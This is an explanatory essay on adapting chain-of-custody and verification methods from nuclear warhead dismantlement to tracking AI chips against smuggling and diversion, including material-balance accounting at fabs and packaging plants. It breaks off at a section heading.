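# Tracking AI Chips with Chain-of-Custody Methods from Warhead Dismantlement

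## What chain of custody means, and why it is proposed for AI chips

A chain of custody is an unbroken, checkable record of where an item has been and who held it, backed by physical evidence that nobody swapped or opened it. In arms control, the item has usually been a nuclear warhead. For more than thirty years, weapons laboratories have studied how a foreign inspector could follow a warhead from storage to dismantlement without learning its design. Some researchers and legislators now want something similar for AI accelerators (here called "chips"), the processors that train and run large AI models. No treaty has yet used a full chain of custody for warheads, and nearly all of the version for chips is still only proposed.

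NTI's *Chain of Custody, Tags, Seals & Tamper-Indicating Enclosures*, a resource page from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, divides the job into establishing that an item is authentic, tracking its movements between facilities and confirming that nobody has altered it. For an inspector standing in a storeroom, this comes down to three questions:

- Is this the same item as last time?
- Has anyone opened or altered it?
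- Is anything missing, or present that should not be?

A tag is a feature or device that identifies one particular item and is hard to copy or move. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container by leaving a permanent and unambiguous trace, but it need not keep anyone out. For counting, inspectors need a declaration to check their count against. Counting is awkward because it also concerns items that nobody has shown them.

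The simplest tag is a serial number, but serial numbers can be copied. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a committee of the US House of Representatives describes smugglers who had already sent servers to China when they learned that an inspection was coming. They copied the servers' serial numbers and attached them to other machines. An inspector who only counted servers and read labels would have found everything in order, even though the original servers were gone.

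### Why warheads raised the problem

Early arms-control treaties counted missile silos, submarines and bombers, which are large enough for satellites to see. The 1991 START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union therefore assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads for counting purposes. A Trident D-5 submarine missile counted as eight, whatever it actually carried, according to the Arms Control Association. New START, in force from 2011, counted missile warheads more directly. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* describes how inspectors could pick a missile at short notice and count its re-entry vehicles, each of which holds one warhead. The host country could cover the re-entry vehicles as long as inspectors could still count them. Each bomber counted as one warhead, though it could carry 16 to 20.

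Neither treaty tracked or limited warheads once they had come off their launchers. New START capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads, while Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* puts total stockpiles at roughly 4,300 for Russia and 3,700 for the United States. Stored warheads can be reloaded, and the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that the two deployed arsenals could nearly double if both countries loaded their missiles and bombers to the maximum.

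Under a treaty that limited warheads themselves, inspectors would have to track them, and warheads move around more than one might expect. *Warhead Monitoring* (Rhoades and DeLand, 2011), a paper from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, describes how a crew replaces one warhead on a land-based missile. The crew takes a spare from storage, removes it from its container at a maintenance building, drives it to the silo and brings the old one back. The spare has now left monitored storage, and the old warhead will probably stay outside the monitoring system until inspectors next visit. A life-extension program puts every warhead of a type through this process, often with disassembly in the middle, and some could spend many months outside the system. A few never return because testing uses them up. Rhoades and DeLand also complained that officials had not agreed on what a warhead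 chain of custody was, so each designer had to guess at the requirements.

No treaty currently uses these methods. New START expired on February 5, 2026. The United States, Russia and China agreed in November to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their statement set out no steps toward limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

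### Host and inspector

The host is the party whose items are under inspection, and the inspector is the party that checks them. Each has reason to distrust the other's equipment, but MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, start from the requirement that both must trust the same system. The host wants to be sure that the system leaks nothing sensitive and does not disrupt normal work. The inspector wants what Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2001) calls authentication, which is assurance that the reported information reflects the true state of the item. These needs conflict, because a more revealing measurement gives the inspector better evidence but also leaks more sensitive information. Similarly, a device left overnight in the host's building is safer for the host but less useful to the inspector.

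Secrecy about warheads is partly a legal duty. In a paper submitted on its joint work with Norway, the UK government (2010) pointed out that unrestricted access would breach non-proliferation obligations as well as reveal national secrets. Even the number of warheads at a given US site was classified when Rhoades and DeLand wrote.

Inspecting chips puts different secrets at risk than inspecting warheads. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) expects chip users to fear that inspections would expose their data and software to spies and saboteurs, and perhaps to object to disclosing where their data centers are. Baker thinks preparation could make these worries manageable, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to share the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. The worries may also be easier to manage because the accelerator itself is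 a commercial product that a determined rival can buy and take apart, so what needs protecting is mostly the work running on it. Inspecting a chip therefore risks exposing little while it is in a sealed crate and far more while it is in use in a data center.

### From wafer to scrap

An accelerator starts as one of many identical patterns on a silicon wafer. After the factory tests and cuts the wafer, a packaging plant mounts the processor beside stacks of fast memory to make the packaged chip. An assembler then puts the chip on a module or board. Server makers commonly install eight modules in a server, and some newer designs link 72 chips in a rack. The equipment then goes to a data center, directly or through distributors and resellers, and years later to a second owner or a scrapyard.

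The item that needs a label changes as a chip goes from wafer to package to module to server. A custody record has to link the labels from each stage, because a server can still have the correct number after someone has removed its chips.

The commercial route also has many hands in it. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who picked out two features that help smugglers. American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but the manufacturing happens outside the United States, where US investigators see less. And designers often do not sell to the final user, so a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller, with an opening for diversion at each sale. (Diversion means moving an accountable item, one that somebody has a duty to declare and account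 for, to a place or user that nobody declared or authorized.)

Companies have sometimes relied on employees to keep custody of chips. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes employees who watched a production run, followed the chips to their destination and accounted for every sealed crate. This method is expensive, open to abuse and hard to use for millions of chips. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) relays a Reuters report that US authorities have instead used spot checks, secretly putting location trackers in shipments they considered high-risk.

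### How many chips go astray

Tavenner cites an estimate that over 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. The closest match is the 466,000 in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), with a 90% interval from 211,000 to about 1.09 million. The newsletter ChinaTalk gives a similar number, 452,000, but in H100-equivalents, which its *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines as a chip's peak speed divided by that of Nvidia's H100. In that unit, Epoch AI's median is 660,000, with an interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

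Epoch AI, a research group, reached this estimate by measuring the same flow in two ways. On the export side, it counted chips reported as diverted in indictments and news stories, then scaled the total up to account for undetected cases. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of black-market vendors by the volume each might sell. The medians were about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, which are fairly close given how wide both ranges are. The weakest input is the share of diversion that is detected, which nobody has measured for chips. Epoch AI used a median of 25%, with a range from 10% to 80%, based partly on comparisons with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

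The known cases total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them account for almost nine tenths of that. One involves servers from the US manufacturer Supermicro. Prosecutors charged a co-founder over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme, and Fortune (2026) reports that the co-founder pleaded not guilty. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips and imported at least 136,000 of them. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that an Nvidia audit found about 86,000 of these but not the other 50,000. Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

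Outsiders still cannot tell whether Nvidia is right. A working chain of custody would have settled the question. If Nvidia is right, about 40% of Epoch AI's list of known cases would have to be removed, a possibility Epoch AI's model allows for. Otherwise, one customer lost more accelerators than many countries own.

Other evidence also suggests that the true figure is not small. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. Customs records can disagree for innocent reasons, but this gap is large. C4ADS (2026), a research organization that works from public records, documented only 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, and 56 chips that Chinese universities and institutes bought, but it says these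 findings are almost certainly an understatement. "Hundreds of thousands" seems a fair estimate overall, and anything more exact depends on the guessed detection rate.

### Smugglers and states

The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls, has the most obvious interest in tracking chips. Its opponents are brokers and front companies seeking profit. Feldgoise told Tavenner that stopping all smuggling would be impossible, and that the aim is to detect and disrupt the large rings. A method is therefore useful if it catches some diversion and makes the rest more expensive. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) recommends that a single body know where each chip is supposed to be, even after it changes hands, and check its location remotely, with physical inspections to follow up leads. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require location checks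 of some kind.

Verifying a treaty would be harder. No treaty limits AI chips today, but Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider what a treaty restricting dangerous AI development would need. They assume the cheater is a well-resourced state that could take chips apart in a good laboratory, order its companies to help, and perhaps make its own chips. Scher and Thiergart propose establishing where the chips are at some starting point and then keeping them under watch. They prefer this to hunting for secret data centers, because many modest sites, with perhaps 5,000 chips each, might together carry out one large training run.

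Baker's history of nuclear inspections describes an early system for checking that countries were not building nuclear weapons. The system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. A chain of custody has the same weakness, since it can only follow a chip that somebody has entered in the record.

It also does not address remote use. Megaspeed rented chips in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, and every chip could have been where its owner said it was. US rules generally allowed this arrangement when Grunewald described it in early November 2026.

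### Warheads and chips compared

Some of the warhead methods carry over to chips better than others, mostly for physical and commercial reasons. NTI counts roughly 12,000 warheads worldwide. If 660,000 H100-equivalents were 3% of the world's AI computing power, the total at the end of 2025 was about 22 million H100-equivalents. The number of physical chips differs, because a recent chip counts as more than one H100, but it must be in the millions. But ownership is concentrated, with five American companies holding about 71% of the total computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

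| | Nuclear warheads | AI accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Number | About 12,000 | Millions |
| Size | Too heavy to lift by hand; stored in special containers | A module fits in two hands |
| Owner | Nine states | Mostly companies, a few of them very large |
| Secrecy | Design secret, often number and location too | Chip on open sale; data and software secret |
| Working life | Decades, with refurbishment | Several years, then resale or scrap |
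| Ability to report on itself | None that an inspector could use | Can sign statements about its identity or state |

There are too many chips for inspectors to examine each one as closely as they would a warhead, but they do not have to. One missing chip, unlike one missing warhead, hardly matters, so inspectors can check samples and accept some error. Concentrated ownership helps less than it might, because the five big owners are the easy ones to monitor. In most of the smuggling cases that Grunewald reviews, the buyer was a little-known company that ordered far more chips than it had any clear use for.

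The largest difference, in the table's last row, is that a warhead needs outside monitoring equipment, while an accelerator is already a computer. Rhoades and DeLand note that equipment must pass strict safety and security reviews before anyone may use it near a warhead. An accelerator can produce an attestation, which is a cryptographic statement about its identity or state, signed with a key it holds. It can also answer timed signals that give a rough idea of where it is. The weak point, according to Scher and Thiergart, is that anyone who extracts the key can fake the chip's location.

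## How weapons laboratories planned to follow a warhead through dismantlement

When the United States retires a nuclear weapon, the military hands it to the Department of Energy, which takes it to the Pantex plant in Texas. Staff there keep it in an earth-covered bunker until a disassembly bay is free. In the bay, technicians remove the casing, electronics and other non-nuclear parts. In most cases the rest goes to a separate cell, where they take the explosives off the nuclear components. *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, by Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, puts the time for all this at five days to three weeks. The plutonium core, called the pit, stays at Pantex in a steel container. The other main nuclear component goes to a plant in Tennessee, and Pantex burns the explosives in the open air.

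An inspector trying to confirm dismantlement would have the most trouble at the bay where the warhead is taken apart, because one tagged container goes in and several containers with no custody record come out. In their plans, the laboratories try to maintain the chain of custody through this step without letting a foreign inspector see inside the bay.

The evidence for these plans comes from paper studies, a 1967 American field test with real weapons, two 1999 equipment demonstrations at American nuclear sites, and exercises in which friendly countries played opponents.

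### Declaring the warhead

The host first tells the inspector which warheads it will dismantle and when, and later which parts it removed. The Department of Energy's *Transparency and Verification Options* (1997) pointed out that even this involved secrets, since the dates and times of warhead movements outside a protected area were confidential under American rules. The department had commissioned the study in 1996 because it anticipated a treaty requiring monitored dismantlement.

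A vague declaration weakens every later check. For example, if the host does not declare the mass of plutonium, inspectors cannot test whether enough of it is there. A written history of the weapon helps a little, and in a 2009 exercise run by Britain and Norway, the host handed over a redacted one with serial numbers, dates and signatures. Cliff and colleagues, who work for the organization that observed the exercise, note that such documents are easy to falsify and need a measurement to back them up.

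### Confirming that it is a warhead

The simplest evidence that an object is a real warhead is where it was found. DeVolpi, in *Tagging and Fissile Material Verification Concepts for Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement* (1990), argued that being mounted on a strategic missile might be enough to identify a warhead, so inspectors should tag it there and then follow it. This works less well for shorter-range weapons, some of which look the same from outside as non-nuclear ones. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) uses the same reasoning in a procedure where inspectors arrive unannounced at a missile site, choose a warhead at random and keep it in joint custody with the host. That warhead then serves as the template for judging every later candidate.

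The 1997 study assumed that whatever arrived at Pantex was a warhead. It warned that proving this might take both radiation measurements and a chain of custody starting at the military base. An X-ray of the container would be far more convincing, but the study considered it too revealing even for two countries that had agreed to exchange classified design data.

Field Test 34, the 1967 trial, suggests how much inspectors lose when they cannot look inside. American officers stood in for Soviet inspectors and examined 72 objects, 40 real weapons and 32 fakes. According to Cliff and colleagues, inspectors who could examine, measure and weigh only the outside judged 48% of them correctly, no better than guessing. Those who could also study X-ray plates got about 80% right. But greater access also exposed more classified information, from 34 items at the lowest level to 112 at the highest over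 the whole test. The organizers had not tried to hide any of these items, so a careful host could expose fewer, though the fakes would then presumably be harder to spot.

### Sealing it, moving it and keeping it waiting

DeVolpi wanted a tag on the warhead's casing and a seal on its shipping container. The seal only has to last until the plant gate, where both sides examine it, and the host can break it once the container is inside. The tag stays on the casing, and inspectors look for it again after dismantlement. With both in place, inspectors don't have to travel with the warhead. They see a closed container at each end of the trip and never learn what is under the casing. DeVolpi thought the seal would have to be better than those that guard ordinary nuclear material, because a government would have both a reason to defeat it and the resources to try.

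*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), which proposes sharing warhead records under cryptographic protection, lists ten kinds of custody transfer, mostly between road crews, rail crews and storage sites. In Russia, different crews handle the road and rail legs, so one trip can add several entries to a warhead's custody record.

The warhead may wait at the plant for a long time. In *A Proposed Approach for Monitoring Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement*, Gerdes, Johnston and Doyle (2001) describe a storage monitor for this stage that their team at Los Alamos National Laboratory demonstrated at Pantex. Staff cover each container with a blanket with a few strong magnets sewn into it at random, and a magnetometer in the bunker can detect a shift of a few millimeters. A notebook computer checks the magnetometer, a camera and a radio tag. While nothing moves, it sends an "All OK"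 signal once a second, encrypted with a one-time key that the inspectors loaded themselves. If something moves, the computer skips ahead in the key, so the inspectors know there is an event to investigate. They take possession of the computer when the bunker next opens.

The signal can be as small as one byte per second, so very little information leaves the bunker. The host could get at the key, but would have about a second to reach the computer, read the key, block the real signal and start sending a false one. This time limit assumes the host has not already found a way to fool the sensors. Gerdes and colleagues said the scheme still raised many questions about software and vulnerabilities.

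### Following it around the plant

The same team's larger design, the Integrated Facility Monitoring System, covers the trip from the bunker to the bays and back. It has four parts:

- a package on each container, with a seal, an infrared tag that flashes a serial number, and a small camera pointed at the seal
- a camera on a cart, which gives a close view while workers attach or remove that package
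- a fixed unit outside each bay, with two cameras and receivers for the infrared tags
- a monitoring station outside the nuclear facility, where the inspectors sit.

The camera on the container shows the seal and a little of the container, but none of the plant around it. This gives inspectors continuous evidence that nobody has touched the seal, whereas an ordinary inspection only compares its state before and after. At the station, software stores the video only when something in the picture changes. An expert system, a program that applies fixed rules, checks the sensor reports against the agreed procedure. It raises an alarm if a container takes too long between two points, the inventory does not add up, or workers have put a seal on incorrectly.

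Gerdes and colleagues wanted the host to buy and maintain all of this equipment, because foreign devices would be slow to get through safety reviews and the host would suspect them of spying. But the inspectors would then worry that the host had rigged its own cameras and seals. One answer is a rule called "choose or keep". The host offers several identical seals, and the inspectors pick one for the container and take one or more of the others home to examine. A host that tampers with some of the seals cannot know which ones the inspectors will examine.

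Video needs a different check, such as asking a worker, without warning, to wave a particular hand at the camera. Inspectors can also have someone spray a spot of paint on a wall, then visit soon afterward to see whether the paint is fresh and its shape matches the video. To test whether the pictures came from the right building, the team put a small screen in the camera's view and sent it their own video feed. The delay before that feed appeared in the returning picture showed that the camera was within a few kilometers. Proposals to locate AI chips by timing their replies also infer distance from signal delay.

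### One container in, several out

At the bay, the seal has to come off and the cameras cannot follow. The plan of Gerdes and colleagues for this step runs roughly as follows:

1. Before any warhead arrives, escorted inspectors search the bay for hidden entrances and undeclared nuclear material. The cameras outside the entrance are already on, and they stay on until the last search.
2. The container arrives within its time limit. Workers cut the seal on camera and take the container in, and the doors close behind it. No pictures come from inside.
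3. Within another time limit, one or more containers come out. The host says which of them hold accountable items.
4. Workers put new tags and seals on those containers. Inspectors can demand a radiation check on some of the others, up to a quota.
5. The accountable containers go to the next bay, where the same steps apply, and eventually into monitored storage.
6. When the batch is finished, the inspectors search the bays again.

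If the room was empty at the start and at the end, and nothing crossed its boundary unrecorded, then the parts that came out must be the parts of the warhead that went in, so inspectors do not need to watch the dismantlement.

Without this, a host could keep its warhead and show the inspectors something else. Gerdes and colleagues point out that plutonium parts presented at the end of the process might be surplus that was never in a complete weapon, or might come from warheads the treaty did not cover. To make the swap, the host would need a way to get the real warhead out or a place to hide it, so inspectors search for trap doors.

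Step 3 is the weak point because inspectors must rely on the host's description of what each container holds unless they use up a challenge. Cameras can be used to count containers but not to distinguish a pit from a box of wiring. The version at Pantex had no radiation sensors, and the one in Nevada had only Geiger counters. DeVolpi's earlier scheme was stronger here because it would measure the nuclear material going in and coming out, and report only whether the two amounts matched and exceeded a declared minimum. The host would set that minimum at perhaps half to three quarters of the true amount, to keep the true amount secret. Inspectors would also find the tag again on the discarded casing, which would link at least one of the outgoing pieces to the warhead they had followed.

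The building's design also affects how easily inspectors can check it. The 2017 proposal suggests curtaining off an area in the middle of a large hall, then removing the curtains so that inspectors can examine the whole space. The British and Norwegian teams reached a similar view from experience. They preferred rooms that inspectors could walk around, and worried that heavily mounded buildings could hide cavities.

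The same difficulty arises when a repair shop takes a server apart. But modules have one advantage over warhead parts, because each can have its own identifier before anyone opens the server.

Gerdes and colleagues called their system a "limited" chain of custody. *Transparency in nuclear warhead dismantlement*, a 1996 conference paper, had already used the term for a chain that starts only when a country declares a warhead to be excess and ends with its nuclear material in storage.

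The 1999 demonstrations, at the Nevada Test Site and then at Pantex, showed that the equipment could pass a nuclear safety review and work inside an operating plant, but not that it could detect cheating. Gerdes and colleagues wrote that existing tags and seals were "far too easily spoofed", and that nobody had thoroughly tested whether close-up video would fix this.

### Where the parts go

After the parts leave the last bay, each accountable container needs a tag, a seal and a place in a monitored store, much as the warhead did. The inspector sees closed containers and may take a limited radiation reading, but the shape and composition of the contents remain secret. The non-nuclear parts are also important, because destroying them makes the weapon harder to rebuild.

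In Field Test 34, inspectors watched the explosives burn and saw other parts smelted or buried. They also tried to compare the total weight of what came out with the weight of the weapons that went in. The work was spread over four plants with different scales and recording systems, and the organizers had trouble keeping the weights accurate. They concluded that a single purpose-built site would be much better.

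### How much access to ask for

The 1997 study compared four levels of monitoring, each at two levels of secrecy. At the lower level, the two countries exchange some confidential information, and at the higher level they also exchange weapon design data.

| What inspectors monitor | Confidence without design data | Confidence with design data | Disruption to the plant | Cost to prepare | Running cost |
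|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Storage, and movement to and from the gate of the dismantlement area | Low | Moderate | Low | $2.5 million | $0.12 million per inspection |
| 2. As 1, plus everything entering or leaving a separate dismantlement zone | Moderate | High | Moderate | $12 million | $5.5 million per year |
| 3. As 1, plus custody to and from each bay, with searches of the bays | Moderate | Moderate to high | Moderate | $6.5 million | $0.2 million per inspection |
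| 4. As 3, plus a view of the dismantlement itself | Moderate | High | High | $6.5 million | $0.2 million per inspection |

The ratings are the study group's own judgments, and the costs are planning estimates for Pantex alone. Still, the comparison between options 3 and 4 supports leaving the room closed. Without design data, watching the work inside the bay was rated no higher than watching the door, and the risk of leaking secrets rose from moderate to high.

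Option 2 is portal monitoring, in which inspectors continuously check everything that passes through the exits of a closed site. The group rejected it for the whole dismantlement area because inspectors would also have searched warheads that were only there for maintenance. Limiting it to a separate zone would have solved that problem but required expensive building work and a permanent inspector presence. Option 3 would have cost about $2.4 million a year to run, assuming the study's maximum of twelve inspections.

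### Choosing the equipment

By 2013 the US government was aiming for field demonstrations of the entire chain within three years, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *End to End Warhead Monitoring* (2013). The designers still had to decide which devices to use where. In fiscal year 2015 a team from several American laboratories and the Pantex plant, with British help, worked through the same imaginary dismantlement three times, as described in *Mapping and Evaluation of Technologies for Maintaining Chain of Custody* (Weeks, Poland and Krementz, 2016). The first time, the team could use only equipment approved under the START and New START treaties. The second time, it could use anything ready for the field, and the third time it could also use equipment it expected to be ready within five years.

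For each case, the team designed the best system it could, weighing verification against cost, disruption and the difficulty of getting equipment certified. It then listed the system's gaps and used them to design the next system. The first case is the closest in this work to treaty practice, although only its equipment had a basis in a treaty.

A later American and British group started from the process and left the devices until last. Krementz, Cunningham and colleagues, in *Boundary-Based Approach to Chain of Custody*, set out five steps: find out what the treaty requires, list the processes that matter, sort them into types, identify the boundaries around each one, and only then choose measures to watch those boundaries. They sort processes by what happens to the item:

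- In a *static* process, such as storage, nothing changes. A sealed room or building is enough, and inspectors need little access to sensitive areas.
- In a *transit* process the item moves but its container stays closed. The boundary has to travel with it, so it is usually the container or the vehicle.
- In a *dynamic* process someone opens the container or removes parts. Tools and people have to cross the boundary, so inspectors rely on cameras and portal monitors that record the traffic without blocking it.

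The group tried this on a "plant within a plant", a disassembly area cordoned off from the rest of a weapons plant, and assumed that inspectors could not enter the rooms where the work took place. The main practical lesson was to finish mapping the process before discussing equipment. The trial tested a planning tool and did not test whether a particular camera or seal would work.

Krementz and colleagues think the categories could be useful outside warhead dismantlement, and they seem to fit chips. A crate of accelerators in a warehouse is static, a shipment is in transit, and a server open on a repair bench is dynamic. If so, most of a chip's life would be fairly easy to monitor, and the effort should go into monitoring repair and scrapping.

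### What happened when people tried it

Britain and the United States have practiced monitoring warhead dismantlement together since the early 2000s. A 1958 agreement lets them share nuclear secrets, so they can test methods on real warheads without a leak between them becoming a security breach. The American agency's account of the first 15 years (National Nuclear Security Administration, 2017) describes four major exercises in giving inspectors controlled access. In the first, at the British plant at Burghfield in 2002, minor issues grew into disagreement and mistrust before the teams began to compromise. In the last, in 2010 and 2011, the United States played "Tachonia" and Britain played "Avalonia". *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (Hauck and Russell, 2016) describes how the two sides negotiated the equipment and procedures, then ended with a visit to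 verify the dismantlement of an Avalonian warhead. Overall, the agency concluded that monitoring is technically feasible, but that the legal, access and secrecy problems are hard and the technology takes a long time to develop.

Britain and Norway could not share secrets, so they used a mock bomb with radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium. They also swapped roles, with Norway playing the nuclear-armed host, "Torland", and Britain playing the inspecting country, "Luvania". The inspectors swept the rooms for radiation, sealed them, and checked people and equipment going in and out. They used an instrument that showed only a green or red light to check whether a closed container held the declared material.

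The UK-Norway Initiative (2010) reports what went wrong in June 2009. Some seals began to peel off the painted walls. Vehicles were almost impossible to seal to the inspectors' satisfaction, and applying and checking so many seals took a long time. The host had covered some tools to protect secrets, but a covered tool could hide a shielded container, and tools in use cannot be sealed. The inspectors also felt that they had started too quickly and should first have thought about how someone might cheat.

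The host had too few staff to escort the visitors and help with the inspection at the same time, and some inspectors took measurements unsupervised. Cliff and colleagues add that the host's staff were supposed to take all the measurements, but a misunderstanding left this to the inspectors, so the host lost control of a major part of the process. Somebody also disturbed the seals, which could have been taken as a sign of a treaty violation. Simulated camera footage showed that an employee who had not been briefed had innocently pulled on a door.

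The inspectors still reported high confidence that the declared objects had moved through the declared process. But nobody in the exercise was trying to cheat, so the result is little evidence that the inspectors would have caught a host who did. In Field Test 34, the hosts attempted 187 deceptions when inspectors analyzed the uranium and plutonium. The inspectors caught seven, mostly because equipment had malfunctioned or laboratory staff had made mistakes. That 4% detection rate does not carry over to seals and cameras, because the deceptions involved laboratory analysis in plants that the host controlled.

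Later exercises brought in more countries. In 2017 the United States, Britain, Norway and Sweden held one called LETTERPRESS at RAF Honington, a former British nuclear weapons base, as reported in ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Touts Role in Multilateral Nonproliferation Program* (2017). Smartt, in *An Overview of Chain of Custody Options for LETTERPRESS*, describes the aim as a realistic exercise that other teams could repeat, with stand-in items that would reveal nothing about weapon design. France and Germany ran two more exercises for the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV). The first focused on procedures and how the participants dealt with each other, and the second, held in Jülich, Germany, in April 2022, added more advanced equipment.

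The British and Norwegian teams did not solve one problem, which they called initialization. None of their measures could confirm that the object they followed had been an "Odin" bomb. The green light meant only that the declared radioactive material was present, and the documents came from the host. If the first object in a chain of custody is a fake, every later seal can be intact and every count correct while the real weapon is somewhere else.

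## Starting the account at the factory and counting chips already in use

An inspector can tell fairly easily whether an AI chip is genuine by switching it on and running a test program, so the problem that the British and Norwegian teams could not solve is milder for chips than for warheads. Establishing how many chips there were at the start is harder. Suppose a country owns 1,000,000 chips and declares 950,000. Inspectors could find every declared chip in place every year, and the other 50,000 would never show up as missing.

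Inspectors can get the starting count for new chips at the factory. To count chips already sold, they have to work backwards from owners and sales records, which is much less reliable.

### What to count

No agreement yet defines what counts as one item. The table compares the options for a batch of a million accelerators, assuming one processor die (the piece of silicon cut from the wafer) per chip, one chip per module, eight modules per server and 72 chips per rack. The entries on removal and reading are rough judgments.

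| Unit | Items to track | How easily someone could remove it | How an inspector could read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die | 1 million, plus all the rejects | Very easily before packaging | From its position on the wafer; out of sight after packaging |
| Packaged chip | 1 million | Easily at first; needs special equipment once it is on a board | From a printed mark, until a heat sink covers it; then electronically |
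| Module | 1 million | In minutes, with hand tools | From a label inside the server, or electronically |
| Server | 125,000 | With two people or a small lift | From a label on the outside |
| Rack | About 14,000 | With a truck and some planning | At a glance |

Counting racks would cut the number of items by a factor of 72 but would miss any chips taken out of them. The packaged chip seems the best choice for the accountable item, with the module, server and rack treated as containers that each have a list of contents. This adds paperwork, since one repair can change several lists.

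*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher and other researchers, would require countries to register every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s and to list the type, number and serial numbers of its chips. H100-equivalents are a sensible unit for setting a limit, but inspectors need to check individual chips.

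### Following chips through the factory

A processor's first identity is its position on a wafer. Before anyone cuts the wafer, a machine tests each die and records whether it passed, along with the wafer's number and the die's coordinates. The manufacturer can write an electronic identity into the die at this stage or wait for the final test after packaging. Waiting is simpler, but a die that disappears between the two tests will then have no electronic identity to search for.

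Some companies already give chips an identity at the factory. Semiconductor Engineering reports that the German chipmaker Infineon loads a cryptographic key there, so that a buyer can later confirm where the chip came from without relying on paperwork. In 2020 Infineon also studied adding location tracking, with the final programming done in secure rooms at a subcontractor. It found that this would raise the price of a $2 microcontroller to $5, and decided against it. The draft treaty puts the price of 16 H100 accelerators at about $500,000, so secure programming could cost far more than $3 per accelerator and still add little to the price.

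With identities in place, inspectors can draw up a material balance, which compares what went into each stage with what came out and what is still there. Nuclear inspectors do this with uranium and plutonium. For chips there would be four linked accounts:

1. At the wafer factory, or fab, wafers started should equal wafers finished, broken and still in process.
2. At wafer testing, the dies on the finished wafers should equal those that passed plus those that failed.
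3. At the packaging plant, the passing dies should equal the dies in good packages, in failed packages and in stock.
4. At the shipping dock, good packages should equal those shipped plus those in the storeroom.

The closing figure of one account is the opening figure of the next, even when another company in another country does the packaging.

Inspectors could save a great deal of work by counting wafers in bulk at the fab and opening a record for each chip only at the packaging plant. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used only about 12% of advanced logic production, but over 90% of both high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and CoWoS, the packaging method that joins the two. An inspector at a fab would therefore see mostly wafers for phones and other products, while one at a CoWoS plant would see mostly AI chips.

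The obvious way for a plant to hide a working die is to record it as a failure, send it out with the scrap and have it packaged elsewhere. It is also not always clear which dies have failed, because manufacturers often switch off the faulty parts of a die and sell the rest as a slower model. The draft treaty would treat defective chips as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction. The same rule could keep rejected dies in the account.

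### A worked balance

All the numbers in this example are invented. Over three months, a fab starts 10,000 wafers with 60 dies on each. Inspectors do not know the exact yield, meaning the share that works, but they estimate from earlier records that 65% to 75% of dies pass their test and 93% to 97% of packages work.

| | Low yield | Middle | High yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dies on the wafers | 600,000 | 600,000 | 600,000 |
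| Dies that pass | 390,000 | 420,000 | 450,000 |
| Good chips expected | 362,700 | 399,000 | 436,500 |
| Chips declared | 380,000 | 380,000 | 380,000 |
| Chips that could be hidden | None | 19,000 | 56,500 |

The declaration is 19,000 chips below the middle estimate, but the plant's operator can blame a bad quarter, and inspectors could not prove otherwise. If yields were at the top of the range, the plant would have 56,500 undeclared chips, enough for eleven of the 5,000-chip secret sites that worry Scher and Thiergart. After four such quarters, 226,000 chips would be undeclared, although no single declaration would look wrong.

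Counting another component narrows the gap. Suppose each chip needs six stacks of memory, and the memory makers' records show that the plant used 2,460,000 stacks, enough for 410,000 packages. If as many as 97% of them worked, the plant would have 397,700 good chips and could hide at most 17,700. Any other good dies would still need memory and a packaging line from another source.

Inspectors can also ask to see the rejects. A plant that assembled 410,000 packages and declared 380,000 good should have 30,000 rejects. If it falsely declared 17,700 working packages bad and secretly shipped them, it will be 17,700 rejects short. If it still has them, more than half of the rejects will work, and testing ten at random would almost certainly reveal this. Yield is a problem only when inspectors have to estimate the number of rejects, so there is a strong case for making plants keep their rejects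 until someone has counted them.

The memory check relies on honest records from the supplier. It helps that three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of this memory. But a state with its own memory industry could falsify both the supplier's and the buyer's figures.

Outsiders can already do a rough version of this calculation. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* multiplies the number of chips by the parts each one needs, allows for yield, and compares the result with total supply. Because the inputs are estimates, only a very large diversion would be noticeable.

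### Baker's design for chip accounts

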